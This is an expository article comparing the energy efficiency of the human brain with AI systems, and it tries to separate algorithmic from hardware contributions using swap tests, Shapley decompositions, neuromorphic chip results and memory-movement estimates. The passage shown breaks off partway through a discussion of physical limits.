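# How much of the brain's energy efficiency comes from its algorithms and how much from its hardware

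## What is the brain's efficiency advantage, and where does it still exist?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. One NVIDIA H100, a data-center graphics processing unit (GPU) used for AI, can draw 700 watts, and developers train their largest models on many thousands of such chips at once. Neuroscientists and engineers have offered two broad kinds of explanation for the difference. The brain's physical material may be better suited to the work than silicon, or the brain may use a more efficient procedure, one that activates few cells at a time and learns a lot from little experience. The distinction matters in practice because engineers would need new kinds of chip to copy the material, but could test many of the procedures in software on the chips they already have.

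The efficiency gap is the energy an AI system uses for a given task divided by the energy a brain uses for the same task. It varies enormously from task to task.

### Neurons and artificial networks

The brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically. As Riaz explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, a neuron receives signals from its neighbors and fires a brief pulse, called a spike, when their combined effect crosses a threshold. Neurons connect at junctions called synapses. The brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion of them, several thousand for a typical neuron. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can trigger the release of a chemical that pushes the next neuron toward or away from its threshold. The size of the push depends on the strength of the synapse. Much of learning consists of changes in those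 strengths, so the brain keeps its memory in the same place it does its processing.

Artificial neural networks keep this basic scheme but leave out most of the biology. Each unit has a number, its activation, which originally stood for a neuron's firing rate. Each connection has a weight, which stands for the strength of a synapse. To update a unit, the processor multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds each product to a running sum, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Multiplying two numbers and adding the product to the sum is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. GPUs do this for whole blocks of units together by multiplying dense matrices (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026, *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*).

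A language model is first trained and then used. Its weights start out random. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a method called backpropagation passes the error backward through the network to work out a small change for every weight. This repeats over an enormous body of text. During use, called inference, the weights stay fixed, and the model reads a prompt and produces its reply one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and a single chatbot reply at around 10<sup>14</sup>, so one training run takes as many calculations as about a trillion replies. Brains don't have these separate phases, since a person's synapses change while the person is using them.

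### Energy per response

The usual comparison is between the power a machine uses and the power a brain uses. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, writes that a real-time conversation with a system like ChatGPT takes at least 100 times the power of the entire brain, and that only a small fraction of the brain is holding the conversation. But comparing power alone ignores how much work gets done, and an array of GPUs can serve many people at once while a brain talks to one.

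*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares energy per word instead. People converse at a median of about 200 words a minute, and a 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in that time, or 6 joules per word. The paper converts public measurements of 12 language models on data-center GPUs to energy per word, at two tokens per word. The models used distinctly less energy per word than the human. This is possible only when the GPUs are well filled through batching, which means processing many users' requests together.

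Two of his assumptions matter little. Most speech falls between 100 and 300 words a minute, so the human figure ranges only from 12 to 4 joules. Two tokens per word is probably too many for English. OpenAI's rule of thumb is three-quarters of a word per token, or about 1.3 tokens per word, and that correction favors the machines.

Attributing the brain's entire 20 watts to speech is much more contestable. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports that the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues reviewed studies of the brain's metabolism and concluded that effortful, goal-directed tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest. Marcus Raichle's *The restless brain* (2015) had also put the increase at often less than 5% of the baseline. Five percent of 20 watts is 1 watt, so counting only that increase, a spoken word takes 0.3 joules, a twentieth of the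 original figure.

Olin-Ammentorp anticipates this and replies that the brain's other activities are not optional, so their energy should be counted. He has a point, since nobody can switch on the language areas and leave the rest of the brain off. But the rest of the brain is also seeing, keeping the body upright and regulating its organs, none of which the language model does. The 5% figure is also too low, because it leaves out the energy used to keep the language areas ready between sentences. A defensible figure lies between 0.3 and 6 joules, but no measurement so far has established where.

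Energy figures for machines also depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that efficiency comparisons mean something only when that boundary and the accounting conventions are explicit. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.151 joules per token for Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, in ordinary conversation on a full GPU. They counted only the GPU, which they put at 50 to 70% of a data center's power. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) included the rest of the server and the cooling, and looked at models with more than 200 billion weights. Their median was 0.31 watt-hours per query, for queries with a median of 300 output tokens. Dividing one median by the other gives a rough estimate of a little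 under 4 joules per token.

The energy used per token also depends on the length of the reply. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a model with only about a billion weights on prompts of some 4,000 tokens. Each output token took 0.72 joules when the model produced 512 of them but 7.46 joules when it produced 10, because the fixed energy used to read the prompt was divided among fewer tokens.

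The table below converts all of these at four tokens to every three words.

| What is counted | Basis | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| Human speech, whole brain | Olin-Ammentorp | 6 |
| Human speech, only the extra energy of a task | 5% figure in Quanta Magazine | 0.3 |
| 32-billion-weight model in conversation, GPU only | Chung and colleagues | 0.2 |
| Models above 200 billion weights, data-center overhead included | Oviedo and colleagues | about 5 |
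| 1-billion-weight model, 10-token reply to a long prompt | Vellaisamy and colleagues | about 10 |

A mid-sized model on a busy GPU uses far less energy than the whole brain, and roughly the same as the energy from the extra watt the brain draws for speech. A very large model uses about as much energy as the whole brain, and far more than speech does if only that extra watt is counted. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, said AI has "probably" caught up with people on energy per answer. That seems about right for everyday conversation if the whole brain's energy use is counted.

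Harder questions take more energy because many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Across the models that Chung and colleagues tested, a conversational reply used 184 joules on average and a reply to a reasoning problem used 4,625. A whole brain uses 4,625 joules in just under four minutes, so a person who needs longer than that to solve the problem uses more energy than the GPU. If only 5% of the brain's energy use is counted, the break-even point is about 77 minutes. Either comparison holds only if the person and the model both get the problem right.

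An efficiency ratio can compare the brain and a machine only on tasks that both can do. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) points out that no existing artificial system can make an omelet in an unfamiliar kitchen. The brain's advantage on a task like that is being able to do it, so there is no ratio to compute.

### Energy and data needed to learn

The comparison is very different for learning. For the human learner, Olin-Ammentorp counts the power used by the whole body, about 100 watts, because the body may be involved in gathering the experience. Over 25 years this adds up to about 22 megawatt-hours, which he estimates is the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion weights from scratch. The brain alone would use a fifth of that.

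A model with ten billion weights is small. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). Zador and colleagues put a frontier model at around 50,000 megawatt-hours, and the research group Epoch AI estimates 310,000 for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI started from 246 million hours of H100 chip time, allowed for other equipment and cooling, and assumed that the chips ran at about three-quarters of their peak power. The number of hours is based on vague public statements by xAI, so the estimate could be far off. If it is right, training Grok 4 took as much energy as about 14,000 human upbringings. The lower figure from Zador and colleagues would still equal more than 2,000. The final training run also accounts for only part of the energy used, since according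 to Ostrovsky, companies use many times as much computation on experiments and on models they never release.

Altman objects that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human," counting both 20 years of food and the evolution of everyone who came before. Olin-Ammentorp already counts the food, and the gap remains. Evolution is harder to dismiss, because a newborn's brain starts with structure that a randomly initialized network lacks. But if we count the energy used by a person's ancestors, we should also count the energy used by the people who wrote the machine's training text, and by their ancestors.

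A better objection is that a company trains a model once and then copies it, while every child has to learn from scratch. Ostrovsky estimates that a reply to a 100-word prompt takes 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in under two minutes. With enough users, training adds almost nothing to the energy used per answer. The energy needed for learning is still large for the developer who trains the model, and for any machine that would have to keep learning by itself in a place its training did not cover. The two learners also end up with different abilities. A frontier model has taken in far more text than anyone could read, but still cannot do many things a child can.

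Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and here too people are far ahead of language models. The energy needed to learn is roughly the number of examples multiplied by the energy spent on each, so a learner could need few examples but still save no energy if it worked very hard over every one. Jacob Cannell's online essay *Brain Efficiency* lists operations per joule, data efficiency and the quality of the learned software as separate measures.

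The term "brain efficiency" can refer to three different advantages. The brain's advantage in energy per response has disappeared by some ways of counting. It still learns with thousands of times less energy than the largest models, at least before the training energy is divided among users. The brain also learns from far fewer examples, but converting that advantage into joules requires knowing how much energy each example takes.

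### Substrate, algorithm and architecture

The substrate is the physical material and devices that carry out a computation: neurons and synapses, or transistors, wires and memory cells. The algorithm is the procedure they carry out, including the rule for learning, described apart from the devices that run it. Architecture here means the pattern of connections between the parts of a network. (Engineers also speak of the architecture of a chip, which is a different thing.)

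The distinction between hardware and algorithm goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. The computational level is what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level is the representation and steps it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. For example, a cash register does addition, but it could use various procedures and run them on either gears or electronics. In this scheme, measuring an efficiency gap means comparing systems that do the same computation, and the dispute is over how much of the gap comes from the algorithm and how much from the implementation. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* also separates these two levels. It attributes the algorithmic part of the gap to the use of large networks in which signals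 run only forward, whereas the brain reuses its circuits through loops.

Architecture is harder to classify as either algorithm or hardware. An AI model's connections are stored in a file that an engineer can move from one chip to another, but a brain's connections are the tissue itself.

*Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) sorts the brain's energy-saving principles differently, into architectural constraints, signaling strategies and learning algorithms, and looks at cells, circuits and cognition within each. This is a convenient list of candidates, but its categories don't match Marr's levels. For example, sending information in occasional spikes is a signaling strategy that software can imitate, but it is also a physical event in a membrane. Zador and colleagues mix the levels too when they trace AI's inefficiency both to hardware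 that separates memory from processing and to models that use billions of weights at every step, whatever the input.

The brain's efficiency advantage may come mostly from its hardware, in which case clever software on ordinary chips will recover little of it. It may come mostly from the brain's algorithms, in which case better learning rules and sparser activity could close most of the gap on existing hardware. Or the two may be inseparable, because each saves energy only in combination with the other.

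## How could an efficiency gap be divided between algorithm and hardware?

Three numbers multiply to give the energy a learner uses:

energy to learn = examples × operations per example × joules per operation

An example is one piece of experience, such as a token of training text. An operation is one arithmetic or synaptic step, such as a MAC, and its energy has to include the energy used to move its data. No learning happens during inference, so the first factor drops out, and the energy of a reply is the number of operations times the joules per operation. Ostrovsky's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations for a frontier training run is the product of the first two factors. Dividing Zador and colleagues' 50,000 megawatt-hours by that figure gives about 2 trillionths of a joule per calculation, which is rough because the two estimates are separate.

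The efficiency gap between a machine and a brain is then the product of three ratios. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 times as many examples, does a tenth as many operations on each, and uses 100 times as much energy per operation. It would use 10,000 times as much energy overall. The number of examples and the number of operations per example both seem to depend on algorithm and architecture. Operations per example depend on the size of the network, the share of it that is active and the learning rule. Energy per operation seems to depend on hardware. If this division were correct, measuring the three ratios would show how much of the gap comes from algorithms and how much from hardware.

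The third label is quite inaccurate. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran one small language model on one H100. Reading a 16,000-token prompt took 0.9 millijoules per token, and generating text at the same length took 9.8 joules per token. The energy differs by a factor of about 11,000, although the arithmetic is nearly the same because each token passes through the same weights. When the GPU processes a prompt, all the tokens are available at once, so it can use each weight it fetches on many of them. When it generates text, it has to finish one token before starting the next, which leaves most of its arithmetic units idle. The algorithm imposes this restriction, but the extra energy is counted under joules per operation.

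### The swap test

A more direct method is to change one thing and leave the other alone. In a swap test, an engineer runs an old and a new algorithm on both old and new hardware, and measures the energy each combination needs to do the same task equally well. This gives four measurements:

| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | A | B |
| New algorithm | C | D |

Going from A to D saves a factor of A/D. There are two ways to get there:

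- Algorithm first: A/D = (A/C) × (C/D)
- Hardware first: A/D = (A/B) × (B/D)

The algorithm's saving is A/C if it changes first and B/D if it changes second. Nothing forces these to be equal, because the first is its saving on the old hardware and the second its saving on the new. The interaction is the part of the combined saving that appears only when both change:

interaction = (A/D) ÷ [(A/C) × (A/B)] = (B × C) / (A × D)

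If the interaction is 1, the two savings are independent and multiply. If it is above 1, each change saves more energy when the other is also made. If it is below 1, the savings partly overlap.

When savings are counted in joules, the algorithm's share depends on whether it changes before or after the hardware, even if the two savings are independent. Suppose a task uses 100 joules, and a better algorithm and a better chip each cut the energy tenfold. The algorithm saves 90 joules if it comes first but only 9 if it comes second. Logarithms remove this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The algorithm's share is log(A/C) / log(A/D) if it changes first and log(B/D) / log(A/D) if it changes second, and in this example both are one half. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) uses logarithms in the same way to divide economic growth among its causes. If the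 interaction differs from 1, the share depends on the order even with logarithms.

Multiplying the speedup from better software by the speedup from better hardware gives the correct total only if the new software would have gained just as much on the old machines. People often assume that it would have. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), for example, cites a 780,000-fold speedup from better software for a class of optimization problems and a 570,000-fold speedup from better hardware over roughly the same period, and multiplies them to get about 450 billion.

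Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, filled in all four cells for another kind of software. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. They ran solvers from different years on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer and counted how many of 200 problems each one solved within 15 minutes a problem. These are counts of solved problems, where more is better, but the arithmetic is the same as for energy. Three of their six solvers are enough to show what can happen:

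| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

With siege as the old algorithm, switching to MapleSat19 multiplies the number of solved problems by 2.1 on either computer. The interaction is therefore almost exactly 1, and the algorithm's share of the improvement is about 44% whether it changes before or after the hardware. With Grasp as the old algorithm, switching to MapleSat19 increases the number of solved problems by 5% on the old computer and 157% on the new one. Moving Grasp to the new computer increases the number by only 4%. The algorithm's share is therefore 5% if it changes first and 96% if it changes second.

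Fichte and his colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. They compared new solvers on the old computer with old solvers on the new one. This comparison shows whether the new solvers or the new computer does more by itself, but it doesn't measure the interaction between them. They also warned that algorithms and hardware can't be separated entirely, since programmers write solvers to exploit new hardware and engineers design hardware for the programs people run.

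### Averaging over both orders

Economists meet the same problem when they divide a pay gap or a change in inequality among several causes. In comparisons between two groups, the choice of baseline can even reverse the conclusion, according to *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026). A common remedy is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It divides a team's winnings by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, made it into a general method for dividing up an outcome. With only two factors there are only two orders, so the algorithm's share is the plain average of its share when it changes first and its share when it changes second. On the logarithmic scale this comes to:

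algorithm's contribution = log(A/C) + ½ log(interaction)

The hardware gets log(A/B) plus the other half.

Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only averaging satisfies together. The contributions add up to the whole, the order of the factors makes no difference, a factor that never changes the outcome gets zero, and scaling or adding outcomes scales or adds the contributions in the same way. Averaging therefore removes the arbitrary choice of which change to make first.

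Averaging doesn't explain the interaction, though. The averaged split is 51% algorithm and 49% hardware for the switch from Grasp to MapleSat19, and 44% and 56% for the switch from siege. The splits are similar, but in the siege case either improvement alone would have given its full benefit, while in the Grasp case either alone gave almost none. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) uses the example of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. A method that changes one thing at a time credits all the enjoyment to whichever was added second. The paper favors reporting the joint effect separately, which seems right for energy too. A company deciding whether to buy new chips needs to know how much they would save with its present software, and the average doesn't show that.

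The averaged shares also depend on how finely the factors are divided. Suppose a saving appears only when sparse activity, low-precision numbers and a new chip are all present. If these count as three factors, each gets a third of the saving, so the two algorithmic ones get two-thirds. If the algorithm counts as a single factor, it gets half. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), a study of the growth of service industries, cautions that the Shapley values it reports for several factors do not add up to the value those factors would have had as one merged factor. The game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to handle factors in groups, but somebody still has to choose the groups, and architecture could go under either algorithm or hardware.

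Averaging needs all four measurements as well, and in AI one of them is usually missing.

### A language model on a neuromorphic processor

Abreu and colleagues' experiment comes close to a complete swap test. The old algorithm is a transformer, the standard design for language models, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The new algorithm is a model from *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), designed to avoid matrix multiplication. Most of its weights can only be −1, 0 or +1, so for those weights the processor adds, subtracts or skips an activation instead of multiplying. Instead of comparing each token with the earlier ones, the model updates a fixed-size summary of them at each step. Both models have 370 million weights.

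The old hardware is the H100, and the new hardware is Loihi 2, a neuromorphic processor from Intel. Each Loihi 2 chip has 120 small cores that keep their weights in memory beside the circuits that use them and send messages only for nonzero values. The researchers put each of the model's 24 sequential blocks on its own chip.

They measured the energy of generating text and of reading a prompt. The last three columns below are ratios of their figures.

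| Task | Transformer on H100 (mJ per token) | New model on H100 (mJ per token) | New model on Loihi 2 (mJ per token) | New algorithm, on H100 | New chip, with new model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating, length 500 | 5,500 | 10,100 | 405 | 1.8 times worse | 25 times better | 14 times better |
| Reading 500 tokens | 11.3 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 times better | 1.6 times better | 3.1 times better |
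| Reading 16,000 tokens | 3.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 4.2 times better | 4.1 times worse | about equal |

For generating text, the new algorithm uses more energy than the old one unless the chip changes too. If the algorithm is changed first, its share of the 14-fold saving is minus 23% and the chip's is 123%. For reading a long prompt, both signs reverse, because the new algorithm saves a lot of energy on the GPU but moving it to Loihi 2 cancels almost all of that saving. Percentage shares aren't meaningful in this case, since the combined saving is about 3% and the algorithm's share comes out at roughly 5,400%.

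The GPU accounts for most of this reversal. From generating at length 500 to reading 16,000 tokens, the new model's energy per token falls more than 10,000-fold on the H100 and about 100-fold on Loihi 2. The H100 improves because a long prompt keeps it busy. Loihi 2 also does better on a prompt, because all 24 chips can work on different tokens at once, whereas in generation one chip works while the other 23 draw idle power. But its energy per token for reading stays at 3.7 millijoules whatever the length of the prompt. Whether the algorithm or the chip saved the energy therefore depends on whether the model is reading or generating.

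All of these figures assume that the algorithm changes first. To change the hardware first, we would need to know how much energy a transformer uses to generate a token on Loihi 2, which Abreu and colleagues did not measure. Call this energy B. If B were 0.22 joules, the chip would cut the transformer's energy by the same factor as the new model's. The interaction would be 1, and the algorithm's share would be minus 23% in either order, so the new algorithm would be a handicap. If B were 5.5 joules, the chip would save the transformer no energy, the interaction would be 25, and the new algorithm would be essential to the result. It would get the entire saving when it changed second, and its share averaged over the two orders would be 38%.

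B is probably well above 0.22 joules. A transformer multiplies matrices it has just computed, and its record of earlier tokens grows with the text. Loihi 2 suits fixed weights and small local states, which is why Abreu and colleagues chose their model for it. This estimate of B is inferred from the chip's design, and nobody has measured it. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reprints most of the energy figures a year later but still includes none for a transformer on Loihi 2.

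Richter and colleagues' own work gives a clearer case of interaction. They retrained the new model so that small activations become exactly zero, which lets Loihi 2 skip about 80% of the model's MACs. A GPU can't easily skip them because the zeros fall in irregular places and its circuits work in lockstep on regular blocks. Richter and colleagues project that the chip's energy per generated token would fall from 405 to 75 millijoules, a factor of 5.4. If the GPU saved nothing, the interaction would also be 5.4, and the whole benefit of the change to the algorithm would depend on the chip. Nobody has run the sparse model on the chip, so the 75 millijoules is a calculation, which assumes that time and energy fall in proportion to the skipped work.

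### How far to trust the numbers

The "1.8 times worse" result on the H100 may be mostly due to software. Multiplying throughput by energy per token shows that the GPU drew about 125 to 135 watts with either model, far below its 700-watt maximum. The new model therefore used more energy mainly because it ran more slowly. Zhu and colleagues used a code library tuned for low-precision weights and found the opposite ranking. With 13 billion weights, their model took 0.7 seconds for one sequence of 2,048 tokens, compared with 3.2 seconds for a transformer. However, they measured time rather than energy, did not report generation separately, and filled the larger models with random weights. Still, a swap test compares particular programs, and GPU programmers have spent years tuning transformers.

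Changing the chip also changed the number format. The GPU models used 16-bit floating-point numbers, while the Loihi 2 version used integers, with 8 bits for the remaining weights and 16 for activations. Some of the 25-fold saving may therefore come from lower-energy arithmetic, and a GPU could have achieved part of that saving too.

The two algorithms didn't perform equally well either. On six standard tests, the transformer averaged 41.1% and the new model 39.6%. Guessing would score about 33%, because most of the tests are four-way multiple choice and the rest are two-way. The new model's margin over guessing was therefore only about four-fifths of the transformer's.

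The Loihi 2 figures are preliminary. Abreu and colleagues measured the 405 millijoules on a working 24-chip system, but left out the layers that turn tokens into activations and activations back into tokens. The output layer would take seven more chips. They also estimated 59 millijoules from a single chip, and expected further tuning to bring the full system close to that. Zhu and colleagues added about 20% to that estimate for communication between chips and reported 70.8 millijoules. The pair is 78 times more efficient than the transformer on the H100 using the 70.8 millijoule figure, and 14 times more efficient using the measured one, which deserves more weight.

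All of these figures are for one user at a time (a batch size of 1), which is the worst case for a GPU. In an audio-denoising experiment in *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (Pierro, Abreu and colleagues, 2025), a small GPU used 8 times as much energy as Loihi 2 on single recordings, but about 1/32 as much on batches of 256. A data center that batches its requests would get little of the 25-fold saving and might use more energy instead.

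An H100 serving one person is also an odd baseline, because nobody trying to save energy would use one that way. Abreu and colleagues therefore tested two other transformers, of 400 and 500 million weights, on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, an edge GPU (one meant for use inside a device) that draws at most 15 watts. Generating at length 500, these used 0.72 and 0.79 joules per token, only about twice as much as the new model on Loihi 2. The transformer on the H100 used 5.5 joules per token, so a smaller conventional chip used about a seventh of the energy, with no new algorithm or brain-inspired design. The remaining factor of two can't be divided between algorithm and hardware, because the comparison lacks two of the four combinations of model and chip. Abreu and colleagues never ran the new model on the Jetson, because the model's GPU code relies on Triton, a programming tool that the Jetson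 doesn't support.

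## How much of the gap is due to the physical hardware?

A synapse could be more efficient than a chip because it uses less energy for each step of the computation, or because it holds the weight that a chip would have to fetch from memory. Chips now need almost as little energy as synapses for the arithmetic, but fetching weights still makes them far less efficient unless many people are using the same model at once.

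### Energy per synaptic operation

Olin-Ammentorp counts each arrival of a spike at a synapse as one operation. Neurons fire about 0.7 times a second on average, so with 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and 20 watts, the brain's efficiency is:

(0.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second) / (20 joules per second) = 3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule

With 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the upper estimate, the brain performs 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Each operation uses between 0.03 and 0.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the synapse count. This includes the energy that keeps the cells alive, because the calculation divides the brain's total energy use by its number of synaptic operations.

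Counting a synaptic event as one MAC is contentious. Olin-Ammentorp himself calls it reductive, and Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, allows up to ten operations per event. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain at 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule, which is 14 to 140 for every synaptic event in Olin-Ammentorp's estimate. It concludes that the brain is about 30 to 3,000 times more efficient than current AI hardware, but that result depends heavily on how many operations each synaptic event is counted as.

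Olin-Ammentorp compared his estimate of 3.5 trillion operations per joule with a survey of 170 AI accelerators. Most accelerators fell below it, and only some of those using 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed it. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) updates the survey but does not include Rubin, NVIDIA's newest data-center GPU.

NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, which allows 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the site's other power use. Each GPU can do 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. A multiply-accumulate (MAC) counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so each GPU can do 17.5 quadrillion MACs a second, or 7 trillion per joule.

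| | Trillion MACs per joule | Picojoules per MAC |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin site, 16-bit numbers | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Rubin site, 8-bit numbers | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Rubin site, 4-bit numbers | 7 | 0.14 |
| Brain, one synaptic event as one MAC | 3.5 to 35 | 0.03 to 0.29 |

At 8 bits, Rubin matches the lower estimate for the brain, and at 4 bits it is twice as efficient. Four bits is a reasonable basis for comparison, since Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that a synapse stores about 4.7 bits. By the upper estimate, the brain is still five times as efficient as Rubin at 4 bits. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, and at that rate chips would close a fivefold gap in about five years.

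NVIDIA also advertises 50 quadrillion operations a second for inference. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that the chip reaches this rate by skipping near-zero values, so the table omits it. The table's figures are peak rates too, which a chip reaches only when its arithmetic units always have data to work on.

### Memory beside computation

A GPU has to fetch most of a model's weights from separate memory chips, whereas in the brain only the spike has to travel. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists the energy used by each part of the A100, an older NVIDIA data-center GPU. One 16-bit multiply-accumulate (MAC) uses 1.4 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit weight uses 210 picojoules from main memory, 150 times as much as the MAC, and 25 picojoules even from the small memory beside each core, 18 times as much.

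Keeping all the weights on the processor would avoid moving them the longest distances, but there isn't room. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory and only 50 megabytes in its largest on-chip cache. Fast on-chip memory needs six transistors for every bit, and recent manufacturing processes have barely shrunk it. Some companies build chips that rely on it anyway, but Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) point out in *RPU* that a model with 70 billion weights then needs four of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips or hundreds of Groq's processors.

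Adiletta and his colleagues propose a better main memory instead. About 74% of the energy used to stream data from today's stacked memory goes into moving the data along wires inside the stack, so they would build smaller stacks with shorter wires. In their model, this design would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, compared with 3.44 for HBM3e, a recent type of stacked memory. That would be a useful saving, but only by a factor of 2.4.

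Cannell worked out how much power a GPU would need to fetch the weights of a network the size of the brain:

- About 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses with 5 bits each hold 10<sup>15</sup> bits.
- Sending a bit along a wire uses about 10<sup>−19</sup> joules per nanometer, and a large GPU's memory is about 3 centimeters, or 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> nanometers, from the processor.
- Reading every weight once therefore uses 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>−19</sup> × 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> = 3,000 joules.
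- Reading them all 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts.

This is 15,000 times the power the brain uses. The brain sends only the outputs of its neurons over comparable distances, and it has thousands of synapses for each neuron.

The 300-kilowatt estimate doesn't depend on Cannell's theory of wires, which has drawn a lot of criticism. His figures amount to 3 picojoules per bit. Using HBM3e's 3.44 picojoules instead gives 344 kilowatts, and using the A100's 13.1 picojoules gives 1.3 megawatts. A check using Rubin GPUs gives 1.1 megawatts, which covers the roughly 430 GPUs needed to store 10<sup>15</sup> bits and their share of the site's other power use. Each GPU can read its entire memory about 67 times a second, so the network would run somewhat slower than Cannell assumed.

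Some of the 15,000-fold difference comes from the algorithm, though. Cannell's machine reads every weight 100 times a second, while an average synapse receives a spike only 0.7 times a second. If the GPU could fetch only the weights it needed, at the same energy per bit, it would draw about 2.1 kilowatts, roughly 100 times the brain's power. This remaining 100-fold difference is due to the hardware.

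### Batching

Olin-Ammentorp models how batching reduces the energy per token:

E(b) = (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to load the weights once, and m is the extra energy that each request needs for its own computation. As b grows, k/b shrinks toward zero and only m is left. For one 16-bit weight on an A100, the figures from Karfakis and colleagues give k = 210 picojoules and m = 1.4 picojoules:

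| Requests in the batch | Picojoules per MAC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 211 |
| 10 | 22 |
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |

With 150 requests, fetching the weight uses as much energy as the arithmetic. After that, larger batches save little.

Real GPUs have further losses at small batch sizes. Adiletta and colleagues measured an H100 at about 2 picojoules per MAC on large batches and 10 to 1,000 times as much on small ones. One reason is that a GPU multiplies blocks of a fixed size and fills the empty places with zeros. When Karfakis and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights on an A100 for only a few requests, the chip did up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed.

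Larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token. They also don't reduce how much the GPU has to read per user from the record of earlier tokens, because each conversation has its own record. The most important restriction is that every request in the batch must use the same weights. A robot working alone has a batch of one. If a thousand assistants had each learned from their own user and changed all their weights, batching wouldn't help them either, because the GPU would have to load a thousand different sets. No two people share synapses, yet their brains are efficient without batching.

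Running many copies of a network on the same GPUs reduces the power needed per copy. Cannell's brain-sized network would fill the memory of about 1,000 GPUs from 2021, but those GPUs could do enough arithmetic to run 1,000 copies at once. Dividing the GPUs' 300 kilowatts among the copies gives 300 watts each. Cannell puts the total at no more than about 1 kilowatt per copy, or 50 times the power of a brain. However, all the copies would have to be the same mind with the same memories.

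### How close the brain is to physical limits

Cannell also argues that the brain's hardware is close to the best that physics allows. He starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat that erasing one bit of information must release. This is k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2, where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. One joule could therefore erase at most 3.48 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits, the figure that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives.

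Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a synaptic operation uses 10 million to 100 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Cannell still puts the brain within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size, because he thinks the practical minimum for a synaptic operation is far higher than the minimum for erasing a bit.

He first argues that a computer can't run at the Landauer limit, since a bit with so little energy would be wrong about half the time or would take forever to switch. An error rate of 1% needs about 0.1 electronvolts, and reliable switching needs about 1 electronvolt, compared with a Landauer limit of 0.018. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules.)

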